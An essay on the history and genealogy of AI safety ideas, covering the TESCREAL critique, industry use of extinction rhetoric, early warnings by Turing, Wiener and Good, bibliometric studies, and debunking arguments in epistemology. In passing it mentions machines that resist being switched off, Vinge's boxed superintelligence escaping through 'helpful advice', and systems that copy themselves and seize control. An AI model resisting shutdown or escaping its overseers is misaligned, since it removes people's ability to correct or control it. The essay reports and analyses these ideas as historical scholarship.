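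Luke Muehlhauser wrote an insider's history in 2012, when he was director of the Singularity Institute. It led up to the institute's own recent work and included a section named after Yudkowsky, which mentioned how bright he had been as a child. Most of Muehlhauser's readers on LessWrong were sympathetic, but several found the tone embarrassing. One compared it to a school textbook about a movement that had ended centuries ago. Another begged him to stop describing a mailing list's work on decision theory as some of the most advanced in the world.

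The readers' complaints about Muehlhauser's history are better genealogy than the history itself. One reader wondered whether Yudkowsky would have thought of friendly AI several years sooner if he had first encountered the singularity in a different Vinge novel, in which a superintelligence threatens a galactic civilization. Foucault wanted historians to record possibilities like this that were never realized. Another reader reported that seeing the story set out plainly had reduced their hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20% to 40%. A third asked Muehlhauser to mention that Vinge was a professor as well as a novelist, because people kept dismissing AI risk as science fiction. The detail was true and worth including, but the reader wanted it included to protect the field's reputation.

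Muehlhauser ran the institute, so his allegiance was clear. He also cited original documents, including an autobiography by Yudkowsky, and called one of Yudkowsky's early works frustrating as well as brilliant. Later historians who are not looking for heroes can still use his references.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres give a much less flattering account in a 2024 paper, which traces the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and much of the alarm about it, to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of an intelligence explosion), cosmism (the hope of colonizing and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (the LessWrong project of learning to reason better), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the far future).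 *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the values behind much of this race are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition" and that, as a result, many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

Torres explained the history in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Gebru. In the early twentieth century, some eugenicists asked why they should stop at improving human beings when they might be able to create something beyond them. This idea became transhumanism, whose modern followers looked to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI instead of selective breeding. Transhumanist ideas then passed through the Extropians to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI companies.

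The evidence for the recent part of this line is strong. Bostrom alone is connected to most of the movements the letters stand for. He took part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, was a close colleague of the cosmist Ben Goertzel, shared offices with effective altruists and helped to found longtermism. Gebru adds that the groups go to the same conferences. They have also shared some donors, such as Thiel.

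There is also some evidence for the older part. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism", became president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk had a short section on the "dysgenic" worry that less intelligent people were having more children, though he thought new technology would make this irrelevant. In 2023 he apologized for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. That year, Microsoft researchers who thought they saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement in which 52 academics also defended claims about racial differences in IQ.

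These facts about particular people and texts belong in the history. But Globaïa, in a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Anyone who says that the movement grew from the earlier use of the word has to show what connected them over those thirty years, and a shared word is weak evidence. The borrowed definition of intelligence is better evidence because readers can check it. But it mentions reasoning, planning and learning, and the Microsoft researchers could have taken a similar definition from any psychology textbook.

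### Who belongs in the family?

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh published a long objection to the TESCREAL story in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and argued that Gebru and Torres had ignored the progressive wing of each philosophy in the acronym. They were still arguing against the acronym in July 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*, which also covered what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might be.

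There was certainly a left wing. In the 1920s J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, British scientists who later supported communism, wrote about growing babies in laboratories and giving people mechanical bodies. Haldane is hard to place in any simple family tree, because he speculated about improving the species in 1923 but by 1938 was arguing in print against compulsory sterilization.

Torres answered this kind of criticism in the 2024 interview with Hendrix, saying that left-wing transhumanists exist but have not contributed significantly to the movement that led to the AI race, which came from a more libertarian strain. This reply is reasonable, since a history of a movement can leave out people who had no effect on it. But the same rule applies to the eugenicists. Neither Good's argument about an intelligence explosion nor Omohundro's about machines that resist being switched off depends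 on eugenics. If Haldane and Bernal are left out because they contributed little to the race for AGI, Huxley probably should be too.

The comparison with conspiracy theories is unfair, at least to the case as Torres put it to Hendrix. Torres said that many people at the AI companies reject the grand vision or don't know how close they are to it, and mentioned contacts at DeepMind who are critical of it. People can work together without conspiring. But Torres also claimed that without these ideologies, people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now, which is a much stronger claim than that the people involved knew each other.

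Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and part of the answer lies in how it came about. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the acronym saved space, because the paper otherwise had to list all the affiliations of someone like Bostrom every time it mentioned him. That is a good reason to abbreviate. But in the same conversation Torres called the bundle "kind of a cohesive entity" that has existed since the late 1980s, and an abbreviation cannot establish that. Gebru said she had not known what cosmism was until they were working on the paper.

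The bundle also contains people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want governments to forbid it. Gebru calls the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse two sides of the same coin, and she has a point, since both groups think AGI would be extraordinarily powerful. But they will give opposite advice to a minister deciding whether to allow a training run.

### A single root

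A bundle of this kind is an ordinary case of descent rather than the sort of origin Foucault rejected, since several movements with separate beginnings came to share members, books and money. The idea of a root is closer to that sort of origin, because a root can seem to explain everything that grew from it. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle, and Gebru, who says her interest was primarily in the eugenics angle, calls the link to eugenics "direct". Torres says of the discriminatory attitudes that "once you start looking for them, they show up everywhere". That may be so, but people who look for one thing in a large archive usually find it, and they would need to look as hard in another archive to know whether what they found was unusual.

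A shameful origin works in the same way as the pure origin Foucault attacked if people think it settles what a thing really is. This is easy to miss when an account traces AI safety ideas to eugenics, because the account seems to fit Foucault's remark about lowly beginnings. Storm has accused genealogy itself of eugenic ties. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the critics a hidden ancestry too, describing almost everything Gebru and Torres say about TESCREAL as an echo of theological and ideological arguments from the early and middle twentieth century.

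Silva's *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, presents the past as directing the present more openly than the other accounts do. Silva argues that AI safety researchers treat racism against Black people as outside their subject, and that this is "not an accident" but a feature of the field's intellectual roots.

Silva later tested part of the argument, and said in advance which results would count against it. Language models classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract, and labelled 2,182 as safety papers. Eight of those mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

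The definitions produced some of this gap. Each paper could have only one main category, and research on discrimination counted as ethics, so little of it was likely to appear under safety. Silva acknowledges that the definitions were the study's main design decision. They less easily explain why only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

So the separation is real, but we can't conclude from these numbers that eugenics caused it. A more recent cause is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set fairness aside as a separate matter in 2016. Silva also mentions two exceptions. Nvidia's safety framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. These exceptions would be hard to explain if the field's roots had determined what safety could mean.

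All three critics are open about where they stand. Silva did the work on a fellowship from Black in AI Safety & Ethics, writes of Black people as "we", and also faults AI ethics for its origins in Western philosophy. Torres was in the movement for ten years and gives three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and learning how utopian movements had turned violent. Gebru says that Google fired her over concerns she had raised, some about language models, and that the movement is preventing her from doing her job. This doesn't make them wrong, but it does suggest checking whether they have been fair to people they have good reason to be angry with.

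Gebru and Torres also record more accidents than their thesis needs. Gebru says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, were outside the bundle for decades, and that the two groups merged through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. She describes well how separate lines came together, but she is less convincing on why the two men began to worry. She points to Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and to a conversation Bengio had with the physicist Max Tegmark. Bengio himself has said that ChatGPT changed his mind. If so, he was reacting to what a machine could do, which a history made up only of ideologies would leave out.

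One of the paper's better arguments doesn't depend on where ideas about AGI came from, and an engineer can consider it without having heard of Julian Huxley. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society has reproduced, Gebru and Torres say that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI.

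### Fear as a business plan

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI companies have found a better method, which is to talk about future catastrophes instead of casting doubt on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. This makes the present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones who can control what they have made.

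O'Sullivan draws a similar conclusion from a longer history in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He follows the idea of superintelligence from the RAND Corporation, where Cold War strategists planned for nuclear war, through Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and effective altruism to the boards of technology companies. He calls the prophecy "a strategy for power" more than a warning about machines.

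According to Kayser-Bril's article, companies began in 2023 to use talk of extinction to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril mostly avoids inferring that this was always the purpose of such talk, and says that executives probably noticed how well the story worked, without needing a secret meeting. In Foucault's terms, they seized warnings that other people had written and turned them to a new use.

O'Sullivan is less careful. He says that the distraction is "neither accidental nor benign", yet his own history includes many people who had nothing to sell. Bostrom, for example, had no chatbot to protect from regulators in 2002. O'Sullivan concedes that the early theorists clarified questions about control that later proved useful, but this has little effect on his conclusion. His dates also need checking, because he has the idea moving in the 1980s and 1990s to a subculture centred on people like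 Yudkowsky, who was an infant in 1980, and on an institute founded in 2000.

A historian who calls something a strategy needs evidence that somebody intended it. Historians know what the cigarette companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Kayser-Bril has nothing comparable for AI and relies on timing. Executives including Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause, but none of them paused. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its words, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. The timing suggests a strategy, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the March letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on.

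Kayser-Bril also says that American government documents from 2016 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But a White House report from that October mentioned that superintelligent machines might drive humans extinct, and concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy. Officials had heard the idea and put it aside years before the companies' letters. This supports Kayser-Bril's broader point that something changed in 2023, but the change was in how seriously governments took an old idea.

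If there was a strategy to help these companies escape regulation, it partly backfired. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models, the same companies the strategy was supposed to help, and that the EU's AI Act has a section on the risks from such models. In 2024 several of these companies had to fight SB 1047 in California.

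Torres and O'Sullivan are both right that the uses of an idea matter, whoever thought of it first. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook its losses, and O'Sullivan thinks this helps to explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. He sees profit as the main motive, while Torres gives at least as much weight to ideology.

O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that it was "never about saving humanity". But OpenAI's founders had set up a non-profit, its board still had the power to dismiss the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, and the directors used that power at great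 risk to the company's value. The pursuit of profit explains the board's defeat much better than its attempt to dismiss Altman.

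## Could ideas about AI safety have failed to arise, and what would that show?

Torres claims that people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now without the TESCREAL ideologies. Counterfactual claims like this are hard to check, and this one is harder because at least five things could have gone differently: whether anyone voiced the worry that machines might escape human control, which concepts people used to describe it (such as goals and alignment), which groups took it up, what institutions donors and governments built around it, and which remedies people who shared it chose. The worry may have been bound to come up even if some of the institutions depended on the price of ether.

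### Changing one thing

To test a claim like Torres's, a historian can imagine one event going differently, keep everything else the same, and look for other routes to the same result. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US Patent Office describing a telephone. If Bell had fallen ill that winter, Americans would still have had telephones before long, but probably not from a company named after him, so the company depended on Bell more than the invention did. The Korean alphabet seems to have depended on King Sejong, since historians know of nobody else who was designing one at the time. Without him, Koreans might have gone on using Chinese characters for centuries.

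Independent discovery is the best evidence that an idea could have arisen in another way, but two people who got it from the same book don't count as independent. Counterfactual reasoning also becomes less reliable the longer the period after the imagined change. We can use it to infer that the telephone would have been invented anyway, but we can infer very little about what American business would have looked like in 1950.

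### Three early warnings

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave that year. Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. That warning was about human pride, which is quite different from the present fear of extinction.

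Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, worried about the speed of machines that learn. An IBM program had learned to beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener thought people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but perhaps too late to stop it. Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine is not a genie and has no will of its own.

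The third warning was Good's half-sentence of 1965 about the need for an ultraintelligent machine to be docile.

If Turing had never given his talks, Good might not have written his paper, because the two had worked together as codebreakers during the war and had talked about thinking machines. Wiener would still have written his. But Turing and Wiener were not fully independent either, since both mention Samuel Butler. In 1863 Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote to a newspaper suggesting that machines were evolving and would one day rule us. He may have been joking, and two years later he published a piece arguing more or less the opposite. Butler's part in this history is easy to miss. Tech Policy Press, which traces the fear to the early days of cybernetics, quotes Wiener on the coming dominance of the machine but leaves out the words "foreseen by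 Butler".

Without Butler, people could still have come to worry about intelligent machines in other ways. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, has robots wipe out humanity. In a 1935 story by the American writer John W. Campbell, thirty years before Good's "intelligence explosion", people set a thinking machine to design a better one, and it improves itself faster and faster. Wiener also knew about the checkers program, and he compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up running their Roman masters. Anyone who has had servants or lost to their own program could come up with the worry, so it would be very surprising if nobody had.

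### Who read whom

Good's influence on the later field is well documented. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes him at length but complains that he did not pursue the most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would not be our tool, just as we are not the tools of rabbits. Yudkowsky dated his conversion to reading a page of Vinge's. Vinge also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but thinks von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress.

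Wiener's influence is harder to trace. In 1984 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned about machines that misinterpret our wishes, and mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", both of which appear in Wiener's article. The shared examples suggest borrowing, and Minsky taught at the same university as Wiener, but the stories are famous and he could have thought of them himself. On LessWrong, a member who came across Wiener's article years later was struck by how much it overlapped with the forum's own discussions, which suggests that people there had mostly worked out the same points without it.

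Good also wrote a paper in 1970 arguing that switching off the power might not work against a machine cleverer than we are, and proposing an association to study the subject. He hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Apparently no article cited the paper for these ideas until 2012. Vinge had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion about locking a machine up. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and would sooner or later get free by giving them "helpful advice".

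So the argument appeared at least twice, and hardly anyone noticed it the first time. The later version reached people who were already talking on the Extropians mailing list and would soon have donors. The attention an argument got depended a good deal on where it appeared, so it is poor evidence of how good the argument was.

### Bottles and paperclips

Forty-three years before Bostrom published his paperclip example, Wiener described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell. Wiener concluded that before we start a machine we can't interrupt, we should be sure we have given it the purpose we actually want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

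Other people reached the same idea without philosophy. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures to move fast and found that some just grew tall and fell over. The idea that a system can follow its instructions literally and miss their purpose therefore seems about as hard to avoid as the worry itself.

The field's more specific concepts could more easily have failed to arise. Yudkowsky and Bostrom usually pictured an agent that calculates how to achieve a goal. Butler's machines have no goals and improve because people keep choosing the more useful ones, much as farmers breed sheep, and people come to depend on them. Giving one machine the right goal would not stop this process. If the field had started from Butler's picture, its early papers might have been about competition between companies, with far less decision theory.

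### Did it have to be alignment?

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether successful sciences had to arrive at the results they did. Andrew Pickering, a historian and sociologist of physics, had argued that physicists in the 1970s could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks. Many physicists find this absurd, because they expect that any civilization that did physics well would discover something equivalent to Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism.

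Hacking pointed out that Pickering's claim is stronger than it may look. Everyone agrees that people might never have studied physics, or might have given it up. Pickering's claim requires that a rival physics could have worked just as well without being ours reworded. Hacking leaned towards inevitability and rated his own belief in contingency at two out of five. Roughly, he thought that history determines which questions scientists ask, but that once they have asked a definite question and can answer it, the answer does not depend on them.

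The off-switch result by Nate Soares and colleagues fits Hacking's view. Anyone who asks how much a calculating agent should value being switched off will find the same trade-off, but nobody has to ask about calculating agents.

To defend Pickering's kind of contingency for AI safety, someone would have to describe a rival field that prevents harm equally well and contains nothing like alignment. It is hard to say whether such a field is possible. Physicists can compare theories by experiment, but humanity's survival would not show that a field aiming to prevent extinction had worked, since humanity might have survived without it.

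In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford points out that scientists often accept a theory because it beats the known rivals. This works only if the right theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of the time supported as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for instance, supposed that every part of a parent's body sends out particles that build the same part in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes from such cases that scientists today are probably missing theories too.

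Something similar happened with AI. Around 2000, people who wrote about dangerous AI mostly imagined a programmer writing a goal into it. Very few pictured a system that learned from an enormous amount of human writing and could discuss ethics long before it could do household chores. Good came closest in 1982, when he proposed giving a machine discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, and letting it work out general theories from them. So the alternative was not strictly unconceived, but the field paid it so little attention that the effect was much the same as if it had been.

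More people work on the problem now, but they won't necessarily overlook less. Stanford has argued that peer review and dependence on grants make modern scientists more conservative. This is a serious concern for a field with a few large donors. His argument applies just as much to people who think AI is safe, since they too may have considered only the dangers someone happened to think of.

### Other people, other words

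If Bostrom had never written *Superintelligence*, academics could still have come to the worry by other routes. The first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, published in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. Bengio says that ChatGPT changed his mind, and OpenAI or another company might have built something like it without the book. Academics would probably still have taken up the subject, but later. A delay of a few years could have mattered a great deal, because Musk and Altman were reading the book shortly before they founded OpenAI.

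China is a useful comparison because its researchers and officials were mostly outside the circle around Oxford and Berkeley. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in a Chinese computing magazine that even if human-like "strong AI" was possible, researchers should not pursue it. His article does not show that the worry would have arisen in China on its own, because the year before, Stephen Hawking had warned a Beijing conference by video that AI might be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. China's 2024 framework for governing AI safety mentions systems that might gather resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people, dangers much like those Omohundro and Bostrom described. Even Chinese cybernetics had links to Wiener, who taught at Tsinghua University in the 1930s.

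China gives better evidence that the concepts could have been different. The usual Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so it is hard to translate the British government's decision to replace "safety" with "security". China also has an idea of chatbot safety that did not come from the Extropians. Its 2023 rules for chatbots require companies to uphold "core socialist values", so a safe chatbot is partly one that avoids certain political opinions.

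American officials also had more than one meaning of "safety" to choose from. Tech Policy Press contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with California's SB 1047. The Blueprint counted discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid, while SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) announced commentaries for the Brookings Institution on how countries outside the West define AI safety and question Western definitions.

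### Safety without extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, provide the best evidence on how much of the field would exist if nobody in it had worried about extinction. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers about AI whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

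Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a classifier that makes errors because somebody mislabelled its training images. The smallest, on "undesirable behavior", included the papers on extinction and on agents that resist correction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh 2025) says that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk.

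Much of this work would surely exist without Yudkowsky, because a company that sells an image classifier wants it to work on blurry pictures. But the search was bound to find a lot of it, since "robust" is an ordinary word in statistics. The search also left out LessWrong and most preprints, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their 11 starting papers included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the sample is not fully separate from the tradition they compare it with.

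Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also call AI safety an organic evolution of older safety research in fields such as aviation. Most of their evidence is resemblance. AI researchers test agents in simulations, much as pilots train in simulators. But similar practices can arise separately, as similar fins did in sharks and dolphins. Showing descent would require finding engineers who moved from those fields into AI safety, or methods that AI researchers borrowed. There are some examples, such as mathematical techniques for verifying software, but a count of papers is not enough to show that they explain the field.

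In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller count research on robustness as AI safety too, but they trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The same kind of paper is therefore traced to aircraft engineers in one study and to philosophers of extinction in the other. Both groups probably contributed, in different proportions for different papers.

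Roytburg and Miller set out to measure how separate safety research is from ethics research. They took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and mapped who had written with whom, leaving out people with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group.

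Their other numbers make the gap look smaller. Of the 4,564 authors on the map, 51% had papers that matched keywords from both lists. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this comes from a few people having very many co-authors. They could link 16.9% of pairs with one person from each group in five or fewer steps from co-author to co-author, against 21.5% with shuffled labels, so there is some separation. Yet they could link only 15% of pairs in which both people worked on ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

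The data begin in 2020, so they can't show how the split came about, but we can consider how one change might have affected it. Suppose *Concrete Problems* had included fairness as a sixth problem in 2016 instead of setting it aside. Fairness researchers had been running their own workshops since 2014 and would probably still have started their own conference, so there would have been two groups anyway. But machine-learning researchers might have learned to count both a biased hiring program and a robot that breaks a vase as safety problems. The thousands of authors with ties to both groups suggest that nothing in the subject ruled this out.

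### What to do about it

The institutions were probably the least inevitable part. Good asked for an association in 1970, but nobody founded an institute for the purpose until decades later. Those institutes depended on a few founders and donors, any of whom might have done something else.

People who shared the worry have also recommended very different remedies. Butler, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, wanted people to destroy every machine. Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their inventions might lead, and called it naive to assume that the faster we use new powers, the better. Vinge thought nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence, because any country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He suggested putting more effort into computers that make people cleverer. Zhou wanted researchers to leave strong AI alone. If a campaigner or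 a company says that anyone who takes the danger seriously must support its plan, these disagreements are evidence against that claim.

Vinge's argument would also make the history of remedies unimportant, because it implies that no remedy could have stopped the machines. Competition is a strong force, but people sometimes resist it. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. A ban on superhuman machines would be harder to keep, because such a machine is worth much more to an army than a cloned baby, but it would not necessarily fail.

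Even the same person could move from one remedy towards its opposite. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

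## Does a contingent origin give a reason to doubt an idea?

Someone commits the genetic fallacy when they infer that a belief is false or worthless merely from how it arose. The Indian mathematician Ramanujan said that a goddess showed him formulas in his dreams. Most of the formulas were correct, and other mathematicians found out which ones by trying to prove them, without having to decide whether the goddess existed.

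Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 book by two American philosophers. Four years later Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, distinguished how someone discovers a theory from what justifies it. He apparently had a personal reason to insist on this distinction. The Nazis, who had dismissed him from his post in Berlin, were condemning theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin". Srinivasan jokes that telling this history wastes her audience's time if Reichenbach was right, since the origin of his distinction would then have no bearing on whether it is justified.

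Nietzsche accepted a version of the point. In section 345 of *The Gay Science*, added in 1887, the year of the *Genealogy*, he allows that a morality may have grown out of an error, but says that discovering this would not even begin to address the question of its value. He compares morality to a medicine, whose value to a patient doesn't depend on what the patient believes about medicine. *I am simply a Nietzschean* cites the passage to defend Nietzsche against the charge that he committed the genetic fallacy.

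### When the cause does matter

Suppose a woman reads ten past four on a station clock and then learns that the clock stopped last week. It may be ten past four, but she no longer has a reason to think so. A debunking argument is meant to take away the reason for a belief in the same way, without showing that the belief is false.

1. People believe something because of a particular cause.
2. That cause would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
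3. They have no other good evidence for it.
4. So they are not justified in believing it.

Critics who trace the fear of AI to science fiction often make this argument but leave out some of its steps. *The Terminator* probably did frighten some people who now worry about AI, and filmmakers would have wanted a murderous machine whether or not real ones were dangerous. The argument works for someone who knows about AI only from films, but not for someone who has since read a good argument or seen what the systems do, unless the critic can show that this evidence is also flawed.

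Showing that a belief could have been otherwise isn't enough to establish the second premise, though people often argue for it this way. In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday and found that mould had got into one of his dishes and that the bacteria near it were dying. If he had washed the dish before he left, he would have formed no belief about penicillin. His belief depended on an accident, but he held it because of what the mould did to the bacteria, so its cause was connected to its truth.

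A belief can also have a bad cause without being contingent. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, and would have in any country or century, but it isn't larger.

Contingency is more worrying when people could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Without his accident, Fleming would have been ignorant of penicillin's effect on bacteria, but he would not have believed the opposite. Much of the contingency in the history of AI safety is harmless in the same way, since people who never came across Good's 1970 paper on switching machines off mostly had no view on the subject.

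### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because he thought Europe would be more exciting. At Oxford he came to accept that sentences true by definition, such as "bachelors are unmarried", differ in kind from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Years later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard, where its most famous critic taught, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard, and he found this disturbing.

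In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) thinks he was right to be disturbed. Setting aside his view of the distinction, he considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers. If there is a fact of the matter, one of them was leading its students to the wrong view, and his only reason to think it was Harvard was that people there disagreed with him. Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that they may not rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it.

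She illustrates the rule with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, find the data compelling and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that the video contained hidden cues for half the participants, all of whom found the data compelling, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reason that because pet therapy works, you must have been in the half that saw no cues. An experimenter might also have seen hidden cues at some time in her life, but she needn't worry, because nobody has given her evidence that she did.

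White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives less weight to discoveries of this kind. He believes, for example, that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory is both the cause of his belief and a good reason for it, so "you just believe that because" doesn't show that anything is wrong. White thinks that when such a discovery does threaten a belief, it does so through something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered because intelligent people at Harvard think he is wrong.

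Vavova answers that people can have the same worry when nobody disagrees. If you learned that a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, including you, you would have reason to doubt what you all believed. White also objects that if people need independent proof that their thinking is reliable, they will end up doubting everything, because they can only check their thinking with more thinking. Vavova's rule avoids this because it requires revision only when there is positive evidence of a mistake.

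Vavova seems to me to have the stronger argument, but her rule helps a critic of AI safety less than the critic might hope. Take a student who joined a campus reading group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there and now fears extinction. She would probably not have this fear if she had joined the rowing club, but that is only Fleming's kind of contingency. It would be more serious if another group had read the same books and concluded that there was nothing to fear. It would be more serious still if her own group mocked people who raised objections, because she would then have a reason, independent of any view about AI, to distrust the group's conclusions. Vavova admits that her rule doesn't specify how much less confident the student should then be.

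### Good luck

Srinivasan doubts that anyone can infer from a belief's history that the believer lacks knowledge. She thinks the critic's best hope is a principle philosophers call safety (unrelated to AI safety), under which you know something only if the way you came to believe it could not easily have led you into error. A critic might say that she is a feminist only because of her education, and that a different education would just as easily have given her different views.

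She replies that she formed her views by reflecting on women's experiences, including her own, rather than simply believing what she was taught, and that people with patriarchal views used a worse method. The critic will say that she is assuming her views are true to call her method better. But the critic also has to assume something about those views to say that both sides used the same method, so neither has a neutral way to settle the dispute. The critic's argument could also be used against the safety principle it relies on, since philosophers are much more likely to believe that principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years.

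Srinivasan says that anyone who keeps a belief after learning its history has to accept that they were lucky in that history. Sometimes this is easy to accept. William Paley, who died before Charles Darwin was born, thought that living things showed the work of a designer. Srinivasan knows better because she was born later, and she can be fairly confident that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. She is much less confident that she could argue a sincere Catholic theologian out of his views on homosexuality.

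Disagreements about AI are partly like the one with Paley. Karnofsky changed his mind after looking for the experts' reasons, and Bengio says he changed his after using ChatGPT, though neither man's upbringing had changed. Other parts of the dispute, such as how much people in the far future matter, may be more like the disagreement with the theologian.

### The pilot's gauges

If a critic debunks a belief, the believer still has to decide what to think instead. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* illustrates this with a pilot who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She starts out 50% confident that she does, then studies her gauges and becomes confident. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this condition do no better than chance at interpreting gauges. Many philosophers think she should return to 50% confidence.

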